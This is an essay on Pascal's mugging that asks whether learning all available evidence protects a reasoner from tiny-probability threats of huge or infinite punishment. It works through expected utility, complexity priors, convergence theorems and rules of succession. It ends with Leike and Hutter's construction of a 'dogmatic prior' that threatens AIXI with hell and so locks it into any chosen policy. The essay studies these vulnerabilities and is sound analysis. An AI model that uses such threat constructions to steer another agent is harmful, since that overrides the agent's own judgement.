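# Does learning all the evidence make a reasoner immune to Pascal's mugging and threats of infinite punishment?

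## The threat and the calculation behind it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. A stranger asks for something small, say five dollars, and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. The victim is nearly sure that the stranger is lying, but still gives the threat a small probability of being true. If the threatened harm is large enough, that probability multiplied by the harm outweighs the loss of five dollars, so the victim should pay, according to the standard theory of rational choice.

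Most people find this absurd. A natural reply is that the victim needs to learn more, since people who make such threats do not carry them out. Would a reasoner that had learned everything its evidence could teach still have reason to pay? The answer depends on what "everything" means, which can be more than one thing. It also depends on the calculation, which this section describes first because evidence can change only some of the numbers in it.

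### Pascal's wager

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. In his unfinished *Pensées*, he argued that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should live as a believer. He thought that everyone has to bet one way or the other, and that the bet favors belief: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." He imagined an opponent objecting that a religious life means giving something up, and answered that the loss is finite, while the prize is an eternity of happiness.

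Modern writers restate this in terms of expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the agent, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, compared with 0 for declining it, so one should take it.

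In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* the argument has three premises. The first is a table of values, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite numbers:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The second premise is that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p, and the third is that a rational person maximises expected utility. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. Wagering for God is therefore the better choice whether p is one in two or one in a quadrillion, and the argument fails only if p is exactly zero.

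Some commentators read Pascal's "misery" as damnation and give it a value of minus infinity in this table. Others take it to be finite, with some support from his remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than His mercy to the elect. If hell has a value of minus infinity, it is worse than any finite loss, and the wager becomes a threat of infinite punishment. Refusing then has an expected utility of minus infinity at any positive p, at least until one includes other possible gods with opposite demands.

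Pascal's argument does not need infinite values, which many philosophers distrust. Hájek and Jackson point out that his audience is finite, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives it the lowest. A finite prize large enough to persuade that person will also persuade the others in this group. If the lowest probability is one in a billion, and believing means giving up one unit of value, then any prize above a billion units is enough.

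### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, named the finite version in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. His mugger claims to have magic powers from outside the simulation we supposedly live in. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented the arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, worked from the top down, so 2^^3 is 2^(2^2) = 16, and 2^^4 is 2^16 = 65,536. The numbers grow faster with threes, and 3^^3 is already 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 levels tall. The observable universe does not contain enough atoms to write that number out in ordinary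 digits. The mugger's number has a fourth arrow, which makes it a chain of 3^^^3 threes joined by double arrows.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009) as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet now and bring back double its contents tomorrow, or ten times its contents. Pascal declines. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal suggests one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

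So the mugger offers days of happy life instead. Pascal values each additional day equally, with no upper limit. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of them. Pascal gives these powers a probability of one in a quadrillion, and puts the chance that the man both has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names his offer only after hearing these probabilities. The wallet is worth one happy day, or one util, to Pascal. Ten quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair, but the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to the dialogue, Russell (2022) writes the expected gain as 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils, against the 1 util Pascal gives up.

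The order of events matters because Pascal agreed to a single probability for any promise before hearing what the promise was. He had resisted the 20,000 livres by lowering his probability as the promise grew, and he gave up that defence by agreeing. The result also depends heavily on the probability he chose. Had he said 10⁻¹⁹, the same offer would have been worth a tenth of a util and he should have kept his money. One of Russell's characters doubts that anybody can reliably estimate probabilities this small. The lower probability would not have protected Pascal for long, though, since a mugger who can promise any finite number of days could multiply the promise by a thousand.

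Both muggings involve finite stakes, unlike Pascal's wager. In Bostrom's version, when Pascal begins to wonder whether infinite values make sense, the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a loss, whereas Bostrom's offers a gain. Refusing a threat may discourage the next one, which gives some people a separate reason to refuse. But in the expected-utility calculation, avoiding a loss counts exactly as much as a gain of the same size.

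### Where the small probability comes from

Bostrom's Pascal more or less makes up his figure of one in 10 quadrillion. A careful reasoner would calculate it by starting with a prior, the probability it gives to a hypothesis before the evidence, and updating that to a posterior, the probability it gives afterwards. To update, it would use the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

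Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a coin has two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. The prior odds that it has two heads are then 1 to 999. The coin lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin is certain to do this, and a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing it, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1,024 to 999, a probability slightly above one half.

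The mugger's speech is also evidence, though people disagree about whether it supports his claims. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that a being with vast powers would be unlikely to demand a wallet. On their view, the speech is much more probable from an ordinary liar, so the likelihood ratio is below one and hearing the speech should lower the listener's confidence in the powers. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that the speech makes the threatened outcome more likely, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan seem right about the powers. But the likelihood ratio only multiplies the prior odds, so a positive prior yields a positive posterior unless the evidence would be strictly impossible if the hypothesis were true, and any positive probability is enough for the mugger's argument.

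That makes the choice of prior important. If a reasoner gives the mugger's story a prior probability of zero, no evidence can ever raise it. Hájek and Jackson describe a much-debated principle that forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. It is usually called regularity, but they suggest "open-minded" as a better word. The principle doesn't specify how much probability an open-minded prior should give each hypothesis.

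The answer Yudkowsky had in mind was the complexity prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It uses a measure of complexity due to Andrey Kolmogorov. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defines the complexity of a string of digits as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program ("print 01 half a million times"), while the results of a million fair coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself.

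The complexity prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight and halves that weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines the prior probability of some data as the chance that a universal computer would print them if coin flips supplied its program. This gives a reason for the halving, because any particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chances of all the programs that print the same data add up to at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest one.

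In his non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter traces the idea to Occam's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that each choice of universal computer gives a slightly different prior, and that in practice the predictions also depend on how one turns a real problem into a string of bits. Neither choice helps against the mugger, because his advantage is so large.

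### How a number outruns its description

The complexity prior makes the mugger's story very improbable. "Magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a short phrase in English, but a program for a world where it is true would have to describe an outer world, its computers and a man who can contact the people who run them. Yudkowsky grants this but argues that the size of the threat can grow far faster than the length of the program, since the prior depends on that length and not on the time or memory the program needs to run.

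If each character takes eight bits, adding an arrow to 3^^3 divides the prior weight by 256 but turns a number of about 7.6 trillion into a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels tall.

If we grant the sceptic that the story needs a million bits, its weight is 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by about 301,000 zeros before the first other digit. The number 3^^4, a tower of only four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by the weight removes only about 301,000 of those digits, which still leaves about 3.6 trillion. 3^^4 is itself negligible beside 3^^^3, and the mugger's number is larger still. Making the story a thousand times longer would not change the outcome, because the mugger can add another arrow to the number.

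Assigning the threat a low probability protects an agent only if that probability shrinks at least as fast as the threatened loss grows. Under the complexity prior, it does not shrink that fast.

### The rule for paying

Let c be the cost of paying and N the size of the threatened loss. The agent suffers the loss with one probability if it refuses and with another if it pays. Write these as q(refuse) and q(pay). Then:

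- expected utility of paying = −c − q(pay) × N
- expected utility of refusing = −q(refuse) × N

The rule is to pay when Δ × N > c, where Δ = q(refuse) − q(pay), because paying then has the higher expected value. For an offer, N is the size of the promised gain, and Δ is how much paying raises the probability of getting it.

The rule uses only the difference in the probability of punishment because paying changes nothing else. If a tyrant punishes half of all the people he meets, whether or not they pay him, the danger is great, but Δ is zero and paying would be a waste. If a mugger punishes three in a trillion of those who refuse and one in a trillion of those who pay, the danger is minute, but with N at a trillion units, Δ × N is 2, and paying is worth it at any price below 2. Δ can also be negative, if the mugger despises people who give in and punishes them more often. Hiller and Hasan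 make the same point against Bostrom's mugger, who talks only about what will happen if Pascal accepts, although Pascal also has to consider what might happen if he declines.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters used this to dismiss the whole problem. He wrote that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might set off a catastrophe in some outer world, but not typing them might do so just as easily, so he goes on typing. With stakes like the mugger's, that argument works only if the two probabilities match almost perfectly. Yudkowsky had already warned that "tiny differentials" between minute probabilities would outweigh everything else in the sum. A participant in a later forum discussion, *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, wrote that with 3^^^3 units at stake, a difference of one part in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is enough to settle the decision.

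Another participant replied that such a small shift can decide the matter only if the agent's probabilities were balanced to that precision before the mugger spoke. If they were not, some other remote possibility was already determining the agent's choices. This is correct, but it makes the problem worse, because the problem then arises even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson go further, arguing that any stranger in a crowd has some chance of repaying a wallet a quadrillionfold, so the agent has no reason to wait for someone to ask.

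No record of experience can bear directly on numbers as large as 3^^^3, so a smaller example is useful for showing what learning can do. Suppose that the agent loses 1 unit by paying and that the mugger threatens a loss of 10¹² (a trillion) units. The mugger never punishes anyone who pays, so Δ is the probability that he punishes a refusal. The agent has refused a billion threats of this kind, and no mugger has ever carried one out.

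With c = 1 and N = 10¹², the agent should pay the next time only if it still thinks the chance of punishment is above 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the same figure as a probability at which an artificial agent that cares only about paperclips would give in to a threat to eradicate paperclips across an infinite universe. A billion refusals without a punishment is far more than any person would experience, but still a thousand times fewer than a trillion.

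## What learning does to the probability of the threat

People who say that a reasoner has "fully learned the statistics of its evidence" may mean that it is calibrated, that its predictions have converged on the true process, or that it knows every fact. Of these, only knowing every fact is enough by itself to make the reasoner safe from Pascal's mugging.

### Calibration, convergence and complete knowledge

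A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. People can check this for forecasts of rain, but not for the probabilities that matter to a mugger's victim.

Suppose a mugger demands 1 unit and threatens a loss of 10¹² units for refusing. One agent believes that muggers punish one refusal in 10¹¹, and another believes that they punish one in 10¹³. The first expects to lose 10 units by refusing, so it pays. The second expects to lose 0.1 units, so it refuses. Now suppose both agents learn of a billion refusals, none of them punished. That record had a 99% chance of occurring if the first agent is right and a 99.99% chance if the second is, so it shifts the odds between them by only about 1%. The record doesn't show either agent to be poorly calibrated, and they still disagree about whether to pay.

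A good record of predictions is even weaker evidence. Leike's doctoral thesis on agents that learn in unknown environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a sequence of zeros and ones in which a one comes up a third of the time. A predictor that wrongly puts the chance of a one at a quarter will guess zero every time, and so will a predictor that uses the true chance, so both make the same mistakes. Similarly, an agent can correctly predict "no punishment" a billion times whether it puts the chance of punishment at one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion.

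Convergence is a stronger condition because it requires the agent's probabilities to approach the true ones. If muggers never punish anyone, an agent that had fully converged would give punishment a probability of zero and refuse. After finite evidence, though, the agent's probability usually still differs from the true one, and the mugger's N multiplies that difference.

Complete convergence would not always help, either. If the mugger's machine punishes a refusal only when a certain rare radioactive decay occurs, and the chance of this really is 10⁻¹¹, an agent that has learned this chance exactly will pay 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 10. It would also pay if the chance were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 3^^^3 lives were threatened, even though it would have nothing left to learn about how the machine works.

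An agent that knew every fact would also know whether the atom would decay. It would know what the mugger will do if it refuses and what he will do if it pays, so q(refuse) and q(pay) would each be 0 or 1, and Δ could only be 1, 0 or −1. The agent would pay only if Δ was 1, meaning that the mugger will punish it if it refuses and spare it if it pays. That is an ordinary robbery with a very large threat, and few people would find it absurd to pay.

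Evidence does not make anyone certain that a generalisation is true. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that someone who generalises from some cases may have missed an exception, while someone who tries to examine all of them is "toiling at the impossible". Rathmanner and Hutter agree, and conclude that nobody should ever be 100% sure of a generalisation. The remaining doubt is harmless for most purposes, but it is enough for a mugger's threat to work.

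### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The strongest results about learning concern convergence, and Solomonoff proved one of them for his complexity prior. Suppose that some computable process generates the agent's observations, possibly with some randomness. At each step, take the squared difference between the agent's probability for the next observation and the true probability. Solomonoff showed that the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite future, is less than

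K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant,

where μ is the true process and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, except in a set of cases whose total probability is zero.

When the true process has no randomness, the probabilities the agent gives to wrong observations add up, over all steps, to at most K × ln 2, where K is now the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence of observations. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693, even though the agent starts out knowing nothing about the sequence.

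The guarantee is much less useful to an agent facing a threat of 10¹² units, which has to bring its probability of punishment below 10⁻¹². A total error of 693 allows an error of 10⁻¹² on about 690 trillion occasions. The agent might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* introduces it with two agents who start with different beliefs about a random process and then watch the same data forever. Their probabilities will come to agree, provided that neither agent has ruled out something that the other thinks possible. The theorem applies to learning when the true process takes the place of one agent. The condition is then that the learner gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability in reality, which mathematicians call absolute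 continuity.

The theorem uses a strict measure of agreement, total variation distance, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to any single event. Blackwell and Dubins showed that this distance shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, again with probability one. This covers events that stretch into the infinite future, such as "no mugger ever punishes anyone". If that statement is true and the learner began with an open-minded prior, the learner will eventually become almost certain of it.

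*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity, the condition about probability zero, is essentially necessary for this kind of agreement. So an agent that protects itself by giving the mugger's story probability zero loses its guarantee of learning the truth if the story is true. To keep that guarantee, it has to give the story some positive probability, which the mugger can use.

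Neither theorem gives a date by which the agent will have learned enough. A world where muggers ignore the first billion refusals and punish the next one looks, until that punishment, exactly like a world where they never punish anyone. After a billion refusals, the agent must therefore give the same probability to punishment for the next one in both worlds. The true probability is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the agent will be wrong by at least a half in one of them. The same argument works for any number of refusals. The theorems still hold in all these worlds, because the agent learns the truth once the punishment comes.

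They also don't establish how accurate the agent is at one particular moment, which is what matters when a mugger makes a threat. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this for a sequence that has so far contained only ones. After n ones, the complexity prior gives a zero a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n, because a program that switches from ones to zeros after n steps has to contain the number n. Simple numbers take fewer bits to specify, so the agent assigns a higher probability to an exception after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093.

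If a 1 records an unpunished refusal and a 0 records a punishment, the record has to be extremely long before the probability of punishment becomes negligible at every step. If the agent has refused exactly 3^^^3 times and can specify that number in five characters of eight bits each, then K(n) is about 40, and its probability that the next refusal brings punishment is around 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. That is just about enough to make it pay 1 unit against a threat of 10¹². Rathmanner and Hutter add that a real agent seldom knows exactly how many observations it has made, and that averaging over the possible numbers smooths out these peaks in probability. This is a fair reply for most purposes, but it makes the agent's safety depend on not knowing exactly how many times it has refused.

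There is a similar result for decisions, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states for an agent whose choices do not affect what it observes. Call the agent's total expected loss L, and call the loss of an agent that knows the true process L*. If no single loss is larger than 1, then

(√L − √L*)² ≤ 2 × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior probability that the learner gave to the true process. This is a strong guarantee if the worst loss is something like a bad bet. Suppose, however, that the true process is one in which muggers never punish anyone, and that the learner gave it a prior probability of one half. The informed agent always refuses, so L* = 0, and L is at most 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. To fit a threat of 10¹² units onto a scale from 0 to 1, we have to divide every loss by 10¹². A total of 1.39 on this scale is 1.39 trillion units, so the guarantee would hold even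 if the agent paid 1 unit to each of 1.39 trillion harmless muggers. If there is no largest possible threat, there is no such scale and no guarantee.

All these results require the agent's prior to cover the true process. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the computability of nature is still an assumption, however general. He also gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can construct a computable sequence it never learns by making each observation whichever of zero and one the predictor considers less likely at that step. A mugger who could run a copy of the agent's program could do the same, punishing a refusal whenever the agent thought punishment was unlikely.

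### What a billion refusals are worth

The theorems are about the long run, so for the running example it is better to calculate the probability directly. The oldest method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that muggers punish refusals at a fixed but unknown rate θ, that each case is independent, and that the agent considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before seeing any evidence.

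If the rate is θ, the chance that n refusals all go unpunished is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over all the possible rates:

P(n unpunished refusals) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

The probability of n unpunished refusals followed by a punishment is

∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next refusal brings punishment, after n that did not:

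P(punishment next) = 1/(n + 2).

When n is a billion, this probability is very nearly 10⁻⁹. The threatened loss is 10¹² units, so refusing has an expected loss of about 1,000 units, compared with 1 unit for paying, and the agent should pay. Under this rule, it would need about a trillion unpunished refusals before the expected loss from refusing fell to that of paying.

Laplace's rule seems much too cautious here. Someone who had watched a billion muggers do nothing would suspect that muggers never carry out such threats, but an agent using the rule can't come to suspect this. The rule spreads the agent's belief evenly over infinitely many possible rates of punishment, so a rate of exactly zero gets a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. After a billion unpunished refusals, the rule gives only about a 50% chance that the next billion will also go unpunished, and no chance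 that punishment will never come. Leike calls this merging weakly, meaning that the agent becomes right about the next few observations but not necessarily about the whole future.

Rathmanner and Hutter repair the rule in the context of a well-known philosophical example about whether all ravens are black. They give half of the prior probability to the generalisation itself and spread the other half evenly, as before. Here the generalisation is that muggers never carry out threats of this kind. If it is true, n unpunished refusals were certain to happen, so

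P(n unpunished refusals) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(n + 1) = ½ × (n + 2)/(n + 1).

A punishment can come only from the other half of the prior, so n unpunished refusals followed by a punishment have a probability of ½ × 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing again gives

P(punishment next) = 1/(n + 2)².

After n unpunished refusals, the probability that muggers sometimes punish has fallen to 1/(n + 2). If they sometimes do, the probability that they will punish this refusal is also 1/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. The overall probability of punishment is the product, 1/(n + 2)², which is about 10⁻¹⁸ when n is a billion.

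The probability of punishment is now a billion times lower, at about 10⁻¹⁸. This is low enough for the agent to refuse when the threat is 10¹² units, since the expected loss from refusing is one millionth of a unit. But if the mugger threatens 10²⁰ units, the expected loss is 100 units and the agent should pay. Starting out 99% confident that muggers never punish, instead of 50%, would only lower the probability by about another factor of a hundred.

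| Prior | Probability of punishment after a billion refusals | Expected cost of refusing a threat of 10¹² | Expected cost of refusing a threat of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| 50% on "never" | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 100 |
| 99% on "never" | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000001 | 1 |

These figures hold only if no mugger has carried out his threat. If one had, "never" would be false, and the agent would go back to using Laplace's rule. With one punishment in a billion cases, its probability of punishment would rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

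The record lowers Δ a long way, but the mugger can look at it before he chooses N. Suppose an agent puts half of its prior on "never" and can resist threats of 10¹⁸. To resist threats of 10²⁰, it needs ten times as many refusals, nine billion more than it has, but the mugger only has to write two more zeros. As long as Δ depends on the record and not on N, no finite record lets the agent resist every threat.

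### A dispute about Solomonoff's theorem

In 2012, two commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, debated whether Solomonoff's theorem already protects the agent. In their version, the mugger offers an enormous number of years of fun, such as 4^^^^4, in return for a payment.

The commenter who thought that the agent was safe began by noting that it makes its prediction after it has heard the offer. Every program that still fits its observations must therefore contain the number X, so the cost of specifying X cancels out. The commenter then compared two programs. One makes the offer and provides the years of fun if the agent pays, while the other only makes the offer. Suppose that each consists of a description of X plus a fixed piece of code. The probability that the mugger keeps his word is then roughly

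2^−(length of the code that delivers − length of the code that only offers).

This formula does not contain X, so the mugger is equally believable whatever he promises. The commenter thought this contradicted Solomonoff's theorem, according to which the agent learns an accurate model of the world. The commenter concluded that the assumption must be wrong, and that the program that delivers what the mugger promises must get longer more quickly as X grows.

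The other commenter replied that the theorem is about a fixed world and a growing amount of data. For each world, the agent's predictions are accurate after some amount of data. In the argument about the mugger, the amount of data stays the same while the world changes with X, so the theorem doesn't apply. The reply also challenged the claim about program length. It is easy to write a program that reads X, prints the offer, waits for an answer, and prints FUN X times if the answer is ACCEPT. A larger X makes this program run longer, but the part that prints FUN needs no more code.

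The second commenter was right on both points. The supposed contradiction actually shows how the mugging arises. If the code for a mugger who delivers is 100 bits longer than the code for one who only makes the offer, the probability that he delivers is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹, however much he promises. An offer worth 10³¹ units then has an expected value of about 8 units, which is more than the 1 unit he asks for.

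A long record of broken promises would lower this probability, but only by a fixed factor. A program in which muggers sometimes keep their promises can fit that record with a short extra rule, for instance that they keep only promises larger than any they have made before. If the rule takes 50 bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the mugger can make up for it by adding 15 zeros to the amount promised.

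The first commenter won one concession. A program that mentions X can also give X years of fun to people who refuse, so the expected value of refusing rises with X too. This lowers Δ but doesn't show that Δ is zero or shrinks as X grows.

### Learning who makes such threats

So far the agent has done little more than count, and Laplace knew that counting leaves out a great deal. Taking the sun to have risen 1,826,213 times, he used his rule to put the probability that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. He immediately added that this figure is only for someone who doesn't know why the sun rises, and that anyone who does should be far more confident that it will. Critics who ignored this remark pointed out that the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance.

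People know a lot about why muggers make threats. Naming a large number takes no effort, and a liar who is believed gets the money. Nobody has found any physical means of simulating and killing 3^^^^3 people, and Hiller and Hasan's doubt that a powerful being would rob anyone applies here too. Someone who understood all this might reasonably give the threat a probability far below 10⁻¹⁸ without ever having met a mugger. This is the best argument that learning protects a reasoner, and I expect most people have it in mind when they say the answer is obvious.

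A very low probability protects the reasoner only if it keeps falling as the threat grows, so learning would have to provide stronger evidence of lying for larger threats. It does so up to a point. Many people could repay a hundred dollars, far fewer could repay a million, and nobody could repay a quadrillion, but a liar can promise any of these sums just as easily, so larger promises are more likely to come from liars. Pascal, in Bostrom's dialogue, therefore reasons sensibly when he trusts the mugger's promise of 20,000 livres less than a promise of 100.

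The way the mugger chooses his number can also be evidence that he is lying. He might ask for the victim's probability and then name a threat just large enough to outweigh it. A being with real powers might do this too, but a liar has more reason to. If liars are a thousand times more likely to do it, the victim should divide the odds that the threat is real by a thousand. But this factor is the same for a threat of 10²⁰ as for one of 10²⁰⁰, so the mugger can offset it by making the threat a thousand times larger.

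To keep the expected loss from growing, the probability of the threat has to fall at least tenfold for every zero the mugger adds. That takes about 3.3 bits of evidence per zero, where one bit halves the odds. Raising the threat from 10¹² to 10²⁰ would have to provide about 27 bits of extra evidence that he is lying, enough to cut the odds by a factor of 100 million. The common reply that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" defeats the mugger only if the evidence against him is this strong.

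For promises of money, a decline of this kind is believable, and an agent could measure part of it. Suppose it finds that people keep a promise of N dollars with a probability of about 1/N², for every N up to a thousand. If this pattern continued forever, larger promises would be worth less and less. But the data would fit equally well if the probability levelled off somewhere above a thousand dollars. If the agent gives a one in a million chance to its levelling off at 10⁻¹², the overall probability it assigns to a promise being kept can never fall below 10⁻¹⁸, and any promise well above 10¹⁸ dollars is again worth paying for. More data about small promises won't help, because the two patterns are the same for those amounts.

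When a threat is as large as the one Yudkowsky's mugger makes, an agent with a complexity prior cannot get enough evidence that the mugger is lying. A threat of 3^^4 units would require about 12 trillion bits of such evidence. But one of the agent's hypotheses is that a being with the necessary powers will make exactly this threat and carry it out. Hearing the threat cannot make that hypothesis less probable, because the hypothesis predicted the threat. Its program is longer than the program for the being alone only by the description of the number, and "3^^4" takes four characters, or 32 bits. The size of the threat can therefore provide only about 32 of the roughly 12 trillion bits the agent needs.

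*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that the mugger's claim also makes other unlikely hypotheses more probable, such as that he is an evil tempter, and that there is no reason to think it favours his own story enough to matter. The post proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires the probability of an event multiplied by its utility to stay within some bound, whatever the agent knows. This would stop the expected loss from growing without limit, but if the bound is 1,000 units, a mugger who asks for 1 unit can still win every time. No amount of data could establish the axiom, because it restricts what the agent may believe about threats far larger than any it has observed. Nor could data establish the leverage penalty, a prior that makes being able to affect N people less probable in proportion to N. Either rule may be reasonable, but the agent would have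 to adopt it before looking at the evidence.

The running example also assumes that the agent has refused a billion times and so knows what happens after a refusal. If it had paid every time, it could have met just as many muggers and still have almost no direct evidence about what they do to people who refuse.

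## Punishments that are never put to the test

The agent that gave half of its prior to "never" puts the probability of punishment at 1/(n + 2)² after n unpunished refusals. If it has instead met a billion muggers and paid them all, n is still zero and the probability is still 1/4. Refusing a threat of 10¹² units then has an expected loss of 250 billion units, so the agent pays again and n stays at zero.

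This agent has never refused a mugger, so its evidence would be the same whether muggers punish every refusal or none. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1, so their odds stay at their prior value.

The agent could escape if it met small threats first. A threat of 3 units has an expected loss of 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit the mugger wants, so the agent refuses. If nothing happens, the probability of punishment drops to 1/9 and the agent can resist any threat below 9 units. Each further unpunished refusal raises that limit, to 16, then 25, and to about 10¹² after a million refusals. But this works only if the threats arrive in a convenient order and the agent thinks that the outcomes of small threats are a good guide to those of large ones. Watching other people refuse would also help, if the agent expects muggers to treat it the same way.

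### The dogmatic prior

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and no computer could run it exactly. It starts with a complexity prior over all computable environments, updates on everything it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected total future reward.

Like the agent that always pays, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not in general the value of those it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the consequences can be. In their setting, every reward lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, and Leike and Hutter scale the total so that the value of a whole future also lies between 0 and 1. They use "hell" for a reward of 0 for ever, which is only 1 unit worse than the best possible future even though it is eternal.

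A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history. For any policy π that a computer can follow, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They add one environment to an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. The added environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π. As soon as the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there.

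They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. The weights add up to less than one, which their framework allows, and only their ratio matters. Hell gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and everything else gets ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment keeps some positive weight, so the prior is still open-minded. The convergence theorems therefore still apply, and the agent learns to predict everything it will actually see.

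However, the agent never learns that the threat of hell is empty. While it obeys π, the hell environment gives every observation the same probability as the ordinary mixture does, so the agent still assigns hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε) after a billion steps of obedience.

Now compare the two choices. Let V be the value the agent expects from continuing to follow π. Both parts of the prior agree about V, so the weights don't affect it. If the agent leaves π, it gets 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 in any other:

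value of leaving π ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Whenever V is greater than ε, obeying π is therefore the only best action. With ε = 0.1 and a policy that earns 0.3, the numbers are:

| | Weight | Value of obeying π | Value of leaving π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell for leaving π | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other environments | 0.09 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | at most 0.09 |

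The agent obeys π whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, even if another action would in fact earn 1 for ever. A single departure followed by any reward above zero would rule out the hell environment. The agent can work this out, but the figure of 0.09 already includes everything it could gain from the discovery. Because it believes a departure carries a 91% chance of hell, it expects to do better by obeying.

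If π is "always pay the mugger", the theorem describes a victim who never stops paying. Suppose that paying leaves the agent with 0.6, while refusing would leave it with 1 if nobody punished it. Then c is 0.4, N is 1 and Δ is 0.91, so Δ × N is greater than c and the agent pays. Unlike Pascal's mugging, this case involves a high probability and a modest loss. Bounding utility is meant to stop enormous losses from outweighing their tiny probabilities, but it doesn't help here because utility is already bounded and the prior makes the worst outcome probable.

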